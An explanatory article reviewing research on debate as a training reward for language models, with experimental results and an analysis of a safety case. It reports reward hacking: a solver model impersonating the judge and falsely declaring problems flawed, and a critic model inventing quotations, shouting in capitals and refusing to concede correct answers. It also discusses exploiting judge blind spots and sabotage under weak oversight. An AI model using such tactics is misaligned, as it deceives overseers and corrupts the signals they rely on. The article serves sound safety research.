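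In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, Bob criticised the solution before the judge decided. The same model played Alice and Bob. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. With Bob, this correlation lasted much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

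| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and training on known answers, or about 45%. Accuracy also didn't fall afterwards, which is probably the more useful result, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training. Debate was slower to reach its peak. The comparison rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with known answers.

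Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated her reasoning. In debates, Alice did not develop the same set of habits, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

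Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions to compare led to faster hacking than showing it one. Making Alice write her work in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and hacking eventually became worse than in the baseline. In preliminary tests, having an opponent that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than having none.

The researchers also trained the model on only a fifth of the problems. Its ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. The researchers suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses vary little from question to question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a debater could learn a trick from a few questions on which it works and then use it everywhere. Counting the questions a judge currently gets wrong would then understate the danger.

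### The opponent also learns to exploit the judge

Bob's reward depends on the same judge, so he too has a reason to exploit its errors. In preliminary experiments with no limit on the length of his criticism, Bob wrote more and more, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players. However, a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

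Even with the limit, Bob mixed real objections with quibbles about a problem's wording. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because conceding earned him less reward. Alice likewise learned to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and solved the problems instead.

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob now invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely said she had misread the problem, and put his claims in capital letters. These tactics easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. She used part of her reply to answer in capital letters too, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

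In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team explain why they can accept some of this. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob's lies are acceptable if they improve that answer. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. But they admit that his capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws fall short of this ideal. They also suspect that strongly trained models will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts this.

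Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge, in an experiment that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses. The proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking grew worse. The DeepMind researchers point out that Wells and colleagues' model had already largely mastered the problems, so it had less left to learn.

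Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse, because the solver only needs to earn more reward for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 98% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. The judge's verdicts are then nearly useless, but a right answer still earns 0.10 on average and a wrong one 0.02. J is therefore 0.08, and training still favours right answers. It would favour wrong answers only if the critic could defeat right answers more often than wrong ones, which could happen on questions where the truth sounds less plausible than the error.

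### When does a critic improve the reward?

A critic can help only if the judge makes good use of what it says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without any training. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a copy of it acted as a critic that was free to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

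Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected right ones about as often. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, rejecting right answers in a particular format only delayed learning, while accepting wrong ones could ruin it.

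Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one critic-judge pair that debate did not help, the judge working without the critic did its own checking in 67 to 82% of the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed. With the critic, that share fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said.

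*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post that adds mathematics problems, reports that debate helped in five of eight comparisons. But the same three researchers suspect that even the better judges were mostly accepting whatever a better critic said. In one successful pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap is probably because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. Still, a judge who defers to the critic shares the critic's errors, and in these experiments the two came from the same family of models and may already have had similar blind spots.

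These critics also gained nothing by misleading the judge. A critic trained to win would gain from it, so a judge who does well by trusting an untrained critic may not do well with a trained one. Elasky and colleagues found that speeches after the critic's first statement made no difference, but in DeepMind's experiments, where Bob had learned to bluff, Alice's reply helped the weakened judge.

### Can a safety case tolerate occasional errors?

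Developers might accept an imperfect judge if a few bad outputs can't do much harm. Buhl and colleagues build their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, on this idea. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The argument makes four main claims:

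1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing strategy.
2. At that equilibrium, at most a small share ε′ of the agent's outputs are wrong.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps this share below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with errors at that rate.

Here ε is a share of the agent's outputs, whereas in Irving's protocol it is a share of the questions that judges get wrong. Buhl and colleagues don't propose a value for it.

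The second claim requires a limit on systematic error in both human judges and the model that imitates them. The debaters train against that model, which may have blind spots that no person has.

The fourth claim, the low-stakes assumption, is that no small number of decisions can do much damage. Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the judge will fail, so they treat every error as the worst possible one. They then ask how many bad actions (Z) the agent would need to sabotage the research, and whether it could take that many before the next reset.

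How reassuring this is depends on whether the errors cluster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.5% of all its actions are bad, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The average run then contains five bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is about one in three million. But if they come in groups of 20, because a single blind spot affects everything the agent does on some topic, one run in four can contain enough for sabotage at the same average error rate.

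For any pattern of errors, the chance of reaching Z errors in a run of n actions is at most nε/Z. To keep that chance below one in 1,000 in this example, ε would have to be 0.002%, or one action in 50,000, which is 250 times stricter than the original 0.5%. The developer can therefore still tolerate occasional errors when judges err together, but has to set the tolerance for the worst clustering instead of the average.

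Time doesn't remove the problem either. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total loss after T decisions that grows in proportion to

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions between updates. Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second, which comes from errors that the judge rewards, stays the same.

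Resetting the datacentre has a similar weakness. It stops one run from passing a plan to the next, but two runs can make the same mistake without communicating if they learned it from the same judge. Buhl and colleagues recognise that copies of one system might coordinate in this way. They also propose debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time, but every debate could miss a flaw in a shared blind spot.

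Buhl and colleagues want guarantees that debaters have explored every strategy that could earn a high reward, so that a dishonest system can't hide its abilities during training. Thorough exploration leads towards honesty when the judge is good, but it also makes debaters more likely to discover a flawed judge's mistakes. Buhl and colleagues accept that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad.

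The worst case may be too pessimistic. A system that aims only to win has no particular reason to exploit the judge's most harmful errors over others. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people make fewer errors where the consequences are severe, and they limit the agent to AI research partly because they expect less moral and emotional bias there. The DeepMind results suggest that an opponent can keep a judge's accuracy from falling for a long time, at least in mathematics.

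The low-stakes argument depends on an error rate that still applies after training. Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating human error with trial debates on questions that have known answers. Developers would have to run these trials with fully trained debaters and repeat them as training continued.
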